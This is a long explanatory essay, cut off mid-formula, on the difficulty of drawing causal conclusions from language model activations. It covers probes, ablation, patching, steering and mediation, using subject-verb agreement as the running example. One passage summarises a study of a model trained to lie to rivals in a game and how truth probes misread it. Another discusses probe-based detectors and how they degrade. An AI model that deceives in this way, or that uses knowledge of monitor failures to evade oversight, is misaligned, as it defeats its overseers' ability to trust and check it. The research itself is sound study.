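# Why it is hard to explain language model behaviour causally from internal vectors

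## Internal vectors, behaviour and three kinds of causal claim

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To calculate those probabilities, it computes many intermediate numbers, arranged in vectors. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, change any of them and run the model again. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, try to use this access to explain behaviour, such as why a model picks one word over another or refuses a request. They have had more success showing that an internal vector is correlated with a behaviour than showing that it causes the behaviour. Understanding why requires knowing where the vectors come from and what kind of claim each experiment can support.

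### From tokens to scores

The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, starts by looking up a vector for each token in a large table. This vector is the token's embedding, and it has a few hundred entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model then works through a stack of layers. At every token position each layer adds two more vectors, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

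rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r₀ is the embedding, aᵢ the attention output and mᵢ the MLP output. The running sum r is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Since layers can only add, a later layer that is to cancel an earlier contribution has to add its negative.

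All these quantities are activations, which are numbers or vectors of numbers that the model computes while processing a particular input. They change from prompt to prompt, unlike the weights, which are matrices fixed by training.

Attention is the only route by which information passes from one token position to another. An attention block has several heads that work side by side. For the current position, a head computes a weight for that position and each one before it, multiplies the residual-stream vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The MLP, by contrast, treats each position separately. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the incoming vector with the neuron's own input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function. That yields a single number, the neuron's activation, which scales a fixed output vector,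 and the MLP adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the stream. (Many recent models use a gated variant with an extra weight matrix, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, but the neuron's activation is still one number.)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, split each logit into one contribution from the embedding, one from each attention head and one from each MLP. This is a slight simplification, because real transformers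 also rescale their vectors as they go, and the contributions add up only if we treat the scaling factor as a constant.

### Why full access is not an explanation

This sum covers only what each component adds to the score directly, so it does not fully explain the output. For the prompt "The parents", one can rank every head and MLP by how far its direct contribution favours "are" over "is". But a head in layer 2 that adds nothing directly to the score for "are" may still matter a great deal, because an MLP in layer 20 takes the head's output as part of its input and would have computed something else without it.

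The individual entries of a residual-stream vector don't explain behaviour either. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that connects to it, and get a model that behaves identically but has different numbers in every entry. The rotation preserves the geometry. A direction is a line through activation space, and the dot product measures how far an activation extends along it. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If both are rotated, all four entries change but the dot product is still 2. This is one reason why researchers look for concepts such as grammatical number along directions instead of in single entries. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which ties the computation to those particular coordinates.

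The residual stream also has to carry the outputs of far more neurons than it has dimensions. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first half of a 50-layer model has about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

Training on the same task can also produce different internal vectors. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers to predict the next state of a simple random process, varying only the random starting point. All three came close to the best achievable accuracy. In each, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations was enough to do the task, and accuracy fell to chance without it. The contents of these subspaces correlated at about 0.99 after a suitable change of coordinates, but the subspaces themselves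 lay almost at right angles to one another, at 75 to 90 degrees. An accurate description of one network in terms of its raw vectors would therefore not have applied to the other two.

A printout of activations is a complete record of what the model computed, but it does not show which of the numbers the output depended on, or what the output would have been if some of them had been different.

### Behaviour as a measurement

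Causal questions need a definite effect, and "the model knows grammar" is too vague to be one. From here on, "behaviour" means a measurable property of the model's output over a stated set of prompts.

The running example is subject-verb agreement. In English a present-tense verb has to match its subject in number, so "The parents" continues with "are" and "The parent" with "is". A convenient measure is the logit difference:

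d = logit("are") − logit("is")

When d is positive, the plural verb is more probable than the singular. The ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the power d, because the softmax total is the same for both words and cancels. At d = 2, "are" is about 7.4 times as probable as "is". Subject-verb agreement suits causal work because the right answer is not in dispute, the two prompts differ in one word, and the outcome is one number.

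The choice of measure can affect how strong an intervention appears. Arora and colleagues take the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. Schiffman adds the logits of "are" and "were" and subtracts those of "is" and "was". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses the ratio of probabilities. On one prompt, the ratio and the logit difference carry the same information, but their averages over several prompts can lead to different conclusions. Two prompts with logit differences of 0 and 6 have a mean of 3, as do two prompts with differences of 3 each. The mean probability ratio is about 202 for the first pair and about 20 for the second. Two interventions that look equally strong by mean logit difference could therefore differ tenfold by mean probability ratio.

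The set of prompts matters at least as much. *Under the Hood* (2018) draws attention to attractors, nouns that stand between subject and verb and have the opposite number. In "The athlete that the managers like", the verb that follows must be singular to agree with "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models do well on simple sentences but struggle with some of the complex structures that people also find difficult, and suggests that the models may rely on narrower patterns rather than one general rule. This is plausible given the architecture. In "The parents", the noun is at the position from which the model predicts the verb, so the noun's own embedding could in principle determine the verb's number without attention. In the athlete example, attention has to carry the subject's number across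 several positions. A cause found with one sentence structure may therefore not be a cause with another, so the benchmark that Arora and colleagues use has four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of prompts per template for finding the relevant components and 40 more for testing them.

### Pearl's three rungs

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work shaped the modern theory of causal inference, sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels, often pictured as a ladder. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, calls them association, intervention and counterfactual, and links them to seeing, doing and imagining. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to the activations of language models. For agreement, the claims are as follows.

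An example of an association is that the residual-stream vector at the last token predicts whether the subject is singular or plural. A researcher can support this claim without intervening on the model, by recording activations on many sentences and training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a vector.

An interventional claim is that changing that vector changes the verb, on average over the prompts. To test it, the researcher sets the vector h to a chosen value h′ during the run, lets the rest of the model compute as usual, and averages the change in the logit difference across prompts. Pearl writes this operation as do(h = h′) to distinguish setting a value from observing it.

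A counterfactual claim is about a single case that has already happened. For example, the model preferred "are" for this sentence, but would have preferred "is" if the vector had been different.

Information from a higher rung can answer questions on lower rungs. For example, someone who knew the counterfactual for every sentence could average them to get the effect of the intervention. Pearl points out that the reverse does not hold.

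A successful probe shows that a vector carries information about grammatical number, but testing whether later layers use that information requires an intervention. For instance, the identity of the word "parents" gives its number away, and traces of that identity appear throughout the network, so a probe will succeed even on vectors whose number information no later layer uses. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) documents such a case in Pythia-70M, a small open model. When the model's activations were broken down into learned features, only some of the features marking plural nouns affected the verb when altered. Removing plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, while intervening on the corresponding singular features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov interpret this asymmetry as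 evidence that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. A two-way probe could hardly have revealed the asymmetry, because a classifier that separates plurals from singulars detects both at once.

Interventions on agreement often work. *Under the Hood* reported an early example in an LSTM, an older type of network. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the study trained a probe for grammatical number, then shifted the activations slightly to move the probe's prediction towards the right answer, and the model's accuracy on agreement rose. Schiffman isolated a single axis in each of six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Removing the axis degraded agreement, and flipping it reversed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. This is good evidence that the axis has an effect, but it covers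 only particular edits on particular prompts and doesn't show whether the model has other ways of arriving at the same verb.

It is also evidence about averages. Suppose an edit raises d by 3 on eight sentences and lowers it by 2 on two others. The mean effect is +2, and a paper could correctly report that the edit pushes the model towards plural verbs. But the counterfactual claim would have the wrong sign for two of the ten sentences.

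This gap is very hard to close in medicine, because a patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it. With a language model, one can run the same prompt again with one vector changed and everything before it exactly as it was. Beckers (2025) writes in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that, for models that behave deterministically, everyone agrees that running the model on a different prompt gives the counterfactual output. The same reasoning seems to cover a changed activation. The logit difference is deterministic in this sense, since the model computes it before any random choice of a word. Joshi and colleagues are stricter, and treat overwriting an activation as only one step of a counterfactual argument, which also needs a model of what else stays fixed. This requirement matters little for the logits of one recorded run, because only the prompt and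 the weights have to be held fixed. It matters more for an ambitious claim such as "had the model represented the subject as singular, it would have written 'is'", because someone has to decide which vector counts as the singular version of this one. Swapping in the vector from "The parent" changes the grammatical number, along with whatever else differs between the two words in the model.

Sampled text raises a further problem, which measuring logits avoids. A chatbot usually draws its next word at random according to the probabilities, so it is unclear what "the same case" includes. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, treat the draw as adding random noise to each logit and picking the largest total, and they hold that noise fixed when they change the model. Suppose "are" and "is" are the only options, d is 1, and the model drew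 "is". An edit then raises d to 2. A fresh run would give "are" with a probability of 88 per cent. Keeping only the noise values that would have produced the original "is" lowers that probability to about 56 per cent. Both procedures agree with every experiment on averages, so no such experiment can decide between them. Beckers, who is concerned with changed prompts, defends the fresh run as the general meaning of the counterfactual and regards the fixed noise as a bias towards the original output that suits only some purposes.

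Published work does not always distinguish between the rungs. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They ranked the claims by their verbs, so a word like "encodes" could count as a strong causal claim even where the researchers using it meant something weaker. They attributed the result more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. For example, Arora and colleagues, like many others, use "counterfactual" for the second prompt in a pair such as "The parents" and "The parent", although an effect averaged over such pairs belongs on the rung of intervention.

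### From reading units to changing them

The field's history follows the ladder to some extent. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, start it in 1986, when David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, still the standard way to train neural networks, and inspected every weight and activation of their small networks to see what rules they had learned. This approach remained popular through the 1990s, but the lists of rules became unreadable as networks grew, and researchers turned to visualisation. In the second half of the 2010s, large pre-trained language models began to perform well without anyone being able to say why, and researchers commonly used probes to find out what the models' vectors contained. Doubts about whether the models used what the probes found helped push the field towards interventions. Researchers first tried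 these in 2017 and 2018, and adopted them more widely from 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues scored individual neurons and attention heads by their causal effect on the output. More recently, many researchers have stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis and instead train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to find more readable features in the activations. Mueller and colleagues class that method as correlational because it finds candidate causes that researchers must still test by intervention.

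## Probes: reading information that the model may not use

Probing is the cheapest way to link vectors to properties of the text, because it needs only recorded activations. To test for grammatical number, one runs the model on a few thousand sentence openings, saves the residual-stream vector h at the last token in one layer, and labels it 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. A linear probe turns each vector into a probability:

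P(plural | h) = σ(w · h + c)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, c is a single number, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and c to give the correct labels as much probability as possible, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A cruder method, which needs no training, sets w to the average plural vector minus the average singular one. In both cases, w defines a direction in activation space.

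The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it was not trained on. The score may be accuracy or the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen plural example higher than a randomly chosen singular one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. A high score shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the vector's entries predicts it on sentences like those in the test.

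### Two numbers and three perfect probes

Suppose an activation has only two entries, (a, b). Both are 1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, so a always equals b. The later layers use only a, giving a logit difference of d = 2a between "are" and "is".

A probe along a, with w = (1, 0), gives every plural sentence a score of 1 and every singular sentence a score of −1. A probe along b, with w = (0, 1), gives the same scores, and a probe along their sum, with w = (1, 1), gives 2 and −2. All three classify every sentence correctly. More sentences would not distinguish them, because a equals b in those too. Standard training would produce a probe along the sum, because it usually penalises large weights, and (½, ½) gives the same scores as (1, 0) with half the sum of squared weights.

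We can change one entry while the model processes a plural sentence. Setting b to −1 leaves d at 2, so the model still prefers "are", although the probe along b now classifies the subject as singular. Setting a to −1 instead moves d to −2, and the verb changes. A probe can therefore decode number perfectly from b even though b has no effect on the output, and we could not have discovered this lack of effect from the recorded activations alone.

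### From decodable to represented

When a probe can decode a property from a model's vectors, researchers often infer that the model represents the property, and then that the model uses it. The first inference is uncertain because some of the probe's success may come from what the probe itself learned in training.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. The real task is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns one of 45 tags (such as plural noun) to each word. The control task replaces these with random tags, one drawn for each word in the vocabulary and used wherever that word occurs. A probe can get the random tags right only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. On vectors from ELMo, an early language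 model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at learning tags with no linguistic content. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

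These results gave researchers a reason to prefer linear or very small probes, and gave them a baseline to report alongside accuracy. Some researchers now design the control around the shortcut that most concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a written-out chain of reasoning would help the model when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes still scored higher than the control.

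*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution at all. It found that a probe based on prompts learned random tags with 74 per cent accuracy, although other tests had suggested that the probe was highly selective. In any case, selectivity guards only against memorising. A probe along b in the example above would pass easily, because two distinct vectors are too few for it to memorise a separate random label for each word.

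Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a deeper objection. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the vector R. A model almost certainly produces a different vector for each word in each sentence, so one could in principle work back from the vector to the sentence. It follows that the vector holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an arbitrary code that gave every sentence its own serial number. On this view one should always use the most powerful probe available, because it gives the closest estimate, and the distinction between finding the grammar and learning the task disappears.

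If "represented" only means that the information is there, a model represents everything that anyone could work out from its prompt. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but left it to others to define ease. One proposal, minimum description length, treats the probe as a way of transmitting the labels. *Bird's Eye* (2021) lists it, along with mutual information, among the later alternatives to accuracy. The objection also came with a stricter baseline, fixed word vectors that ignore context. Vectors from a multilingual version of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, gave more information about parts of speech than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. Most of what such probes find seems to come from knowing which word it is.

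Ease of extraction is also the best argument for linear probes. Attention heads and MLP neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a later layer could extract in one step whatever a linear probe can decode, though the probe's success doesn't show that any layer does.

### From represented to used

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and observing how the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then fed the altered vectors into BERT's word-prediction layer. Deleting any direction can make predictions worse, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.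 Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy, % (most common label) | Word prediction after removal, % | After random removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
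| Start of phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode where phrases start and end, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property reduced BERT's accuracy, though six is a small number to generalise from. BERT may still use phrase boundaries, because earlier layers may already have used them, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. When the word to be predicted was masked, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

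The large drops are harder to interpret, because removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six tests. With the original procedure, random deletion lowered accuracy more than targeted deletion in two of them. They then tried newer methods that remove only one direction per label, 41 for grammatical relations. Accuracy fell to 79 or 87 per cent, depending on the method, while random deletion left it near 94. So BERT seems to use this information, but most of the original drop came from deleting other information along with it.

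Deleting too little is just as misleading. Many studies remove only the single direction that their probe found, and conclude from an unchanged output that the model does not need the property. In the two-number example, deleting b leaves the same information in a. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found similar duplication in small models trained to track a running state, such as how deeply brackets are nested. After the deletion, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. When Jiang removed all the directions that a linear probe could use, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their task accuracy, compared with less than 3 per cent for random deletions of the same size.

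Amnesic probing led later work to pair probes with interventions. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) call this causal probing, as opposed to correlational probing, in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, though their own method doesn't use a probe. For subject-verb agreement, it moves the activation in the direction that most raises one verb's logit relative to the other's. At the last layer, this means adding the difference between the two verbs' unembedding vectors. This changes the verb efficiently, but it would work whether or not the model represented number there, so on its own it provides little evidence about the role of number.

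### Readable before causal?

If a property can be decodable without being used, it may also become decodable and come into use at different times in training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked both in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested eight snapshots of each model, from training step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four families of tasks. In each test, Xun measured how well a linear probe could decode the task's target variable from the residual stream, and how well the model's own logits separated the answers. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation, and compared the effect on the right answer's logit margin with that of adding random vectors of the same length.

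The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. At that step, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers were near chance, at 0.524, and they passed 0.9 only at the last snapshot. Pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, where chance alone would produce about two exceptions. In four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push moved the output away from the right answer. In the fifth, in the largest model at step 8,000, it moved the output towards the right answer, but this effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

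"Lag" suggests that the causal effect arrives eventually, but Xun found none even in the finished models. The null results are also weaker than they look. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016 logits, which is below the noise level that Xun measured for the two largest models. Xun tried several strengths and found no response, but each push was at a single layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that an edit of this kind can take hold and then fade within a few layers, whereas the same edit across a range of layers reaches the output. Xun also reports no control task, so the near-perfect decoding at step 1,000 may reflect little more than the wording of the prompts. The results for Xun's preregistered hypotheses about when steering becomes effective were indeterminate, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models counted as "weak" under rules fixed in advance. The study still shows that a probe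 can be almost perfect while a push along its direction has no measurable effect.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a partial explanation. In four finished models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to only a small set of directions, equivalent to about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, and this set varied with the context. Ordinary probes put much of their weight elsewhere. The two-number example shows why that weakens steering. Imagine 100 identical copies of a, of which later layers read one. A probe that spreads its weight evenly is perfectly accurate, but a push of length 1 along it moves the copy that matters by only 0.1. Shafran and Geva confined their probes to directions with a large average effect on the output. The median steering score rose by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while accuracy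 in detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. (Breaking a probe into learned features does not remove the need for such checks, because the features closest to its direction need not be the ones the model uses, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).)

### When the data change

The three probes in the example are equally good only while a equals b. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game with the same structure. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer always match, so a "truth probe" trained on those conversations might equally be a probe for the expected answer. With rivals, the two are always opposite. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to rivals every time, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006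 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, but its score shows that the information was still there. The first probe's score alone could easily have been mistaken for a sign that the model was hiding the truth or had stopped representing it.

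Probes for factual truth show similar reversals. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but up to layer 10 they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. Probes can also fail when the topic or format changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes for correct answers on one question set, and these probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three others, where 0.5 is chance.

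Despite these failures, evidence suggests that truth probes pick up more than surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published truth probes with classifiers given only the words, and the probes transferred substantially better. But a probe can beat that baseline and still be useless. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the wording classifier got none right, and the probe on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model got 7 per cent right.

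Training probes on more varied data helps, as expected if the problem is coincidences like a = b. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on several question sets together raised transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in the three models with detailed results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those types, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

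### The case for probes as detectors

A probe can help flag false answers or malicious prompts without identifying their cause, as long as its score rises when they occur. It also needs almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe's confidence on medical questions had no correlation with the effect of steering on the same case (r = −0.002), but its signal was still useful for deciding when the model should decline to answer. Some probes also keep working when the data changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to spot cases where a model had mixed up which item belongs to whom. Without retraining, they detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, under each of three changes, such as new vocabulary.

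This is a good defence as long as the correlation lasts. Causal knowledge helps even a detector when the correlation breaks, because a probe along a will still predict the verb and a probe along b will not. The correlation may break because the model has changed, even if the text has not. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which further training that never targeted the probes left their average score on unfamiliar data at 0.376, below chance. According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), operators normally have to retrain their probes with each new model. But retraining on convenient examples can produce a worse probe. For one variant of the prompt in Jayabahu's game, a probe newly trained on ally conversations scored 0.080 with rivals, while an older, unchanged probe scored 0.986. Both had been perfect on allies.

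## Ablation, patching and steering: what each intervention measures

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can decode, one has to change the activation and see how the output changes. The usual methods are all versions of Pearl's do(h = h′), but they differ in where the new value h′ comes from, and therefore in what they measure. In the table, h(x) is the activation's value on the prompt x.

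| Intervention | Operation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | do(h = 0) | How much does the output depend on the component contributing anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | do(h = average of h over a set of prompts) | How much does it depend on the component departing from its average on this prompt? |
| Resample ablation | do(h = h(x″)), with x″ drawn at random from a set of prompts | How much does it depend on the activation coming from this prompt and not some other one? |
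| Activation patching | do(h = h(x′)), with x′ chosen to differ from x in a known way | How much of the difference in output between x and x′ passes through h? |
| Steering | do(h = h(x) + αv) | How far does the output move when one adds α times the vector v? |

The choice of replacement activation can change the result a great deal. Suppose a neuron's activation h is 5 on "The parents", 3 on "The parent" and 4 on average, and the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is d = 2(h − 4). The plural prompt gives d = 2 and the singular prompt gives d = −2. In the plural run, patching in the singular activation changes d to −2, mean ablation changes it to 0, and zero ablation changes it to −8. Zero ablation produces a far stronger preference for "is" than the singular prompt does because it removes the neuron's constant output of 4 along with the part that tracks grammatical number.

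In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. They recommend patching from a second prompt, which tests one difference at a time and tends to keep activations closer to values the model normally computes. Many papers treat resample ablation as a form of patching, since both copy a real activation from another run. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) suggests zero ablation when no contrasting prompt is available.

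Steering differs from the other interventions because v need not be anything the model computed, and α can be larger than any change the model makes by itself. Successful steering is evidence that the output responds to v, but only weak evidence that the model relied on v before the edit. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat locating a component and steering with it as separate stages. One set of directions can sometimes serve both purposes. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, trained a small subspace for both, and adding the right vector within it produced 94.8 per cent of the requested answers on new prompts.

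### One patching experiment

The choice of original and counterfactual prompts determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that handle the language. To study subject-verb agreement, a researcher might use "The parents" as the original prompt and "The parent" as the counterfactual. Patching between them would miss any component that behaves the same way on both, such as one that detects that a verb should come next.

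The researcher runs the model on "The parents", saves its activations and records a logit difference of, say, 4. The same measurement on "The parent" gives −2. The next step is to pick one activation, such as the output of the layer-5 MLP at the last token, and run "The parent" again with the saved plural value in its place. Everything before that point computes as it did for the singular prompt, and everything after it recomputes with one plural vector among its inputs. Suppose the logit difference is now 1. The normalised effect, in the form used by *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), is

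(patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5

The patch restored half the gap. It also made "are" more probable than "is", so a researcher who recorded only which verb was more probable would have counted it as a complete success.

The researcher then repeats the run for other components and averages over many pairs of prompts. Some papers divide the amount restored by the gap for each pair and then average the results, while others divide the average amount restored by the average gap. If a patch restores 3 units of a 6-unit gap in one pair and all of a 1-unit gap in another, the first method gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.57.

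### Sufficiency and necessity

This experiment put an original activation into the counterfactual run, which researchers call denoising. It tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising goes the other way, putting a counterfactual activation into the original run to test whether the behaviour needs the original one. (The names come from calling the original prompt "clean" and the other one "corrupted".)

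The two tests can give opposite answers. For example, two attention heads, A and B, might each signal a plural subject. In one model, d is 4 if at least one head gives the signal and −2 otherwise. In another, d is 4 if both heads give it and −2 otherwise.

| | Noising A in the plural run | Denoising A in the singular run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices (OR) | d stays at 4 | d rises from −2 to 4 |
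| Both heads are needed (AND) | d falls from 4 to −2 | d stays at −2 |

In the OR model, ablating one head changes nothing, but restoring one head fully repairs the behaviour. In the AND model, ablating one head breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one repairs nothing. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would therefore miss both heads by ablating them in the OR model or restoring them in the AND model.

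The gap between the two results has an exact form. According to Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction:

interaction = d(original) − d(denoised) − d(noised) + d(counterfactual)

The interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + (−2) = −6 for the OR model and 4 − (−2) − (−2) + (−2) = 6 for the AND model. It measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and it is zero if everything downstream is linear.

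Agreement is an easy case because the prompts differ in one word. Noising and denoising ranked attention heads almost identically on it, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The rankings matched less closely on indirect-object identification, where a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names, but it fell to 0.509 with a less similar second prompt, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

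A real case in the same task resembles the OR model. GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads that promote the right name, and backup heads that take over when the name movers are ablated. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that noising gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Holding selected downstream components at their original values, so that they could not compensate, changed the scores to 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

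A further complication with denoising is that a late activation already contains the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing, whereas the neuron's saved activation reflects both words. Similarly, restoring the final residual-stream vector at the last token always restores the whole output, so we can't learn from this where the model computed it.

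### Mediation and the choice of mediator

Causal mediation analysis provides the general framework for these experiments. It asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Here the cause is the change of prompt, the outcome is the logit difference, and the total effect in the worked example is 4 − (−2) = 6. The effect that passes through the mediator is the indirect effect. Written out for each direction of patching, it is

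noising: d(x) − d(x; do(h = h(x′)))

denoising: d(x′; do(h = h(x))) − d(x′)

The terminology can mislead readers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising version the natural indirect effect and the denoising version the pure indirect effect, but Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for the denoising version.

The indirect effects of different components can overlap, so they cannot be treated as shares of the total effect. Patching an early head, for example, also changes every later component that takes the head's output as input. Path patching separates these effects by letting the patched value reach only one chosen component. It can show, for instance, whether a head affects the output directly or only through a particular MLP.

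The result also depends on the choice of mediator. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and nearly 37,000 MLP neurons. Patching whole layers takes few runs, but each patch transfers every difference between the prompts at once. Heads and neurons are more specific, but testing neurons one at a time can miss an effect that requires several, and n neurons have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Directions may correspond better to concepts, but there are infinitely many of them. As Mueller and colleagues note in their survey of mediators, researchers therefore need a separate tool, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, to propose which directions to test.

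To patch a single direction u of length 1, one replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

do(h = h(x) + [u · (h(x′) − h(x))] u)

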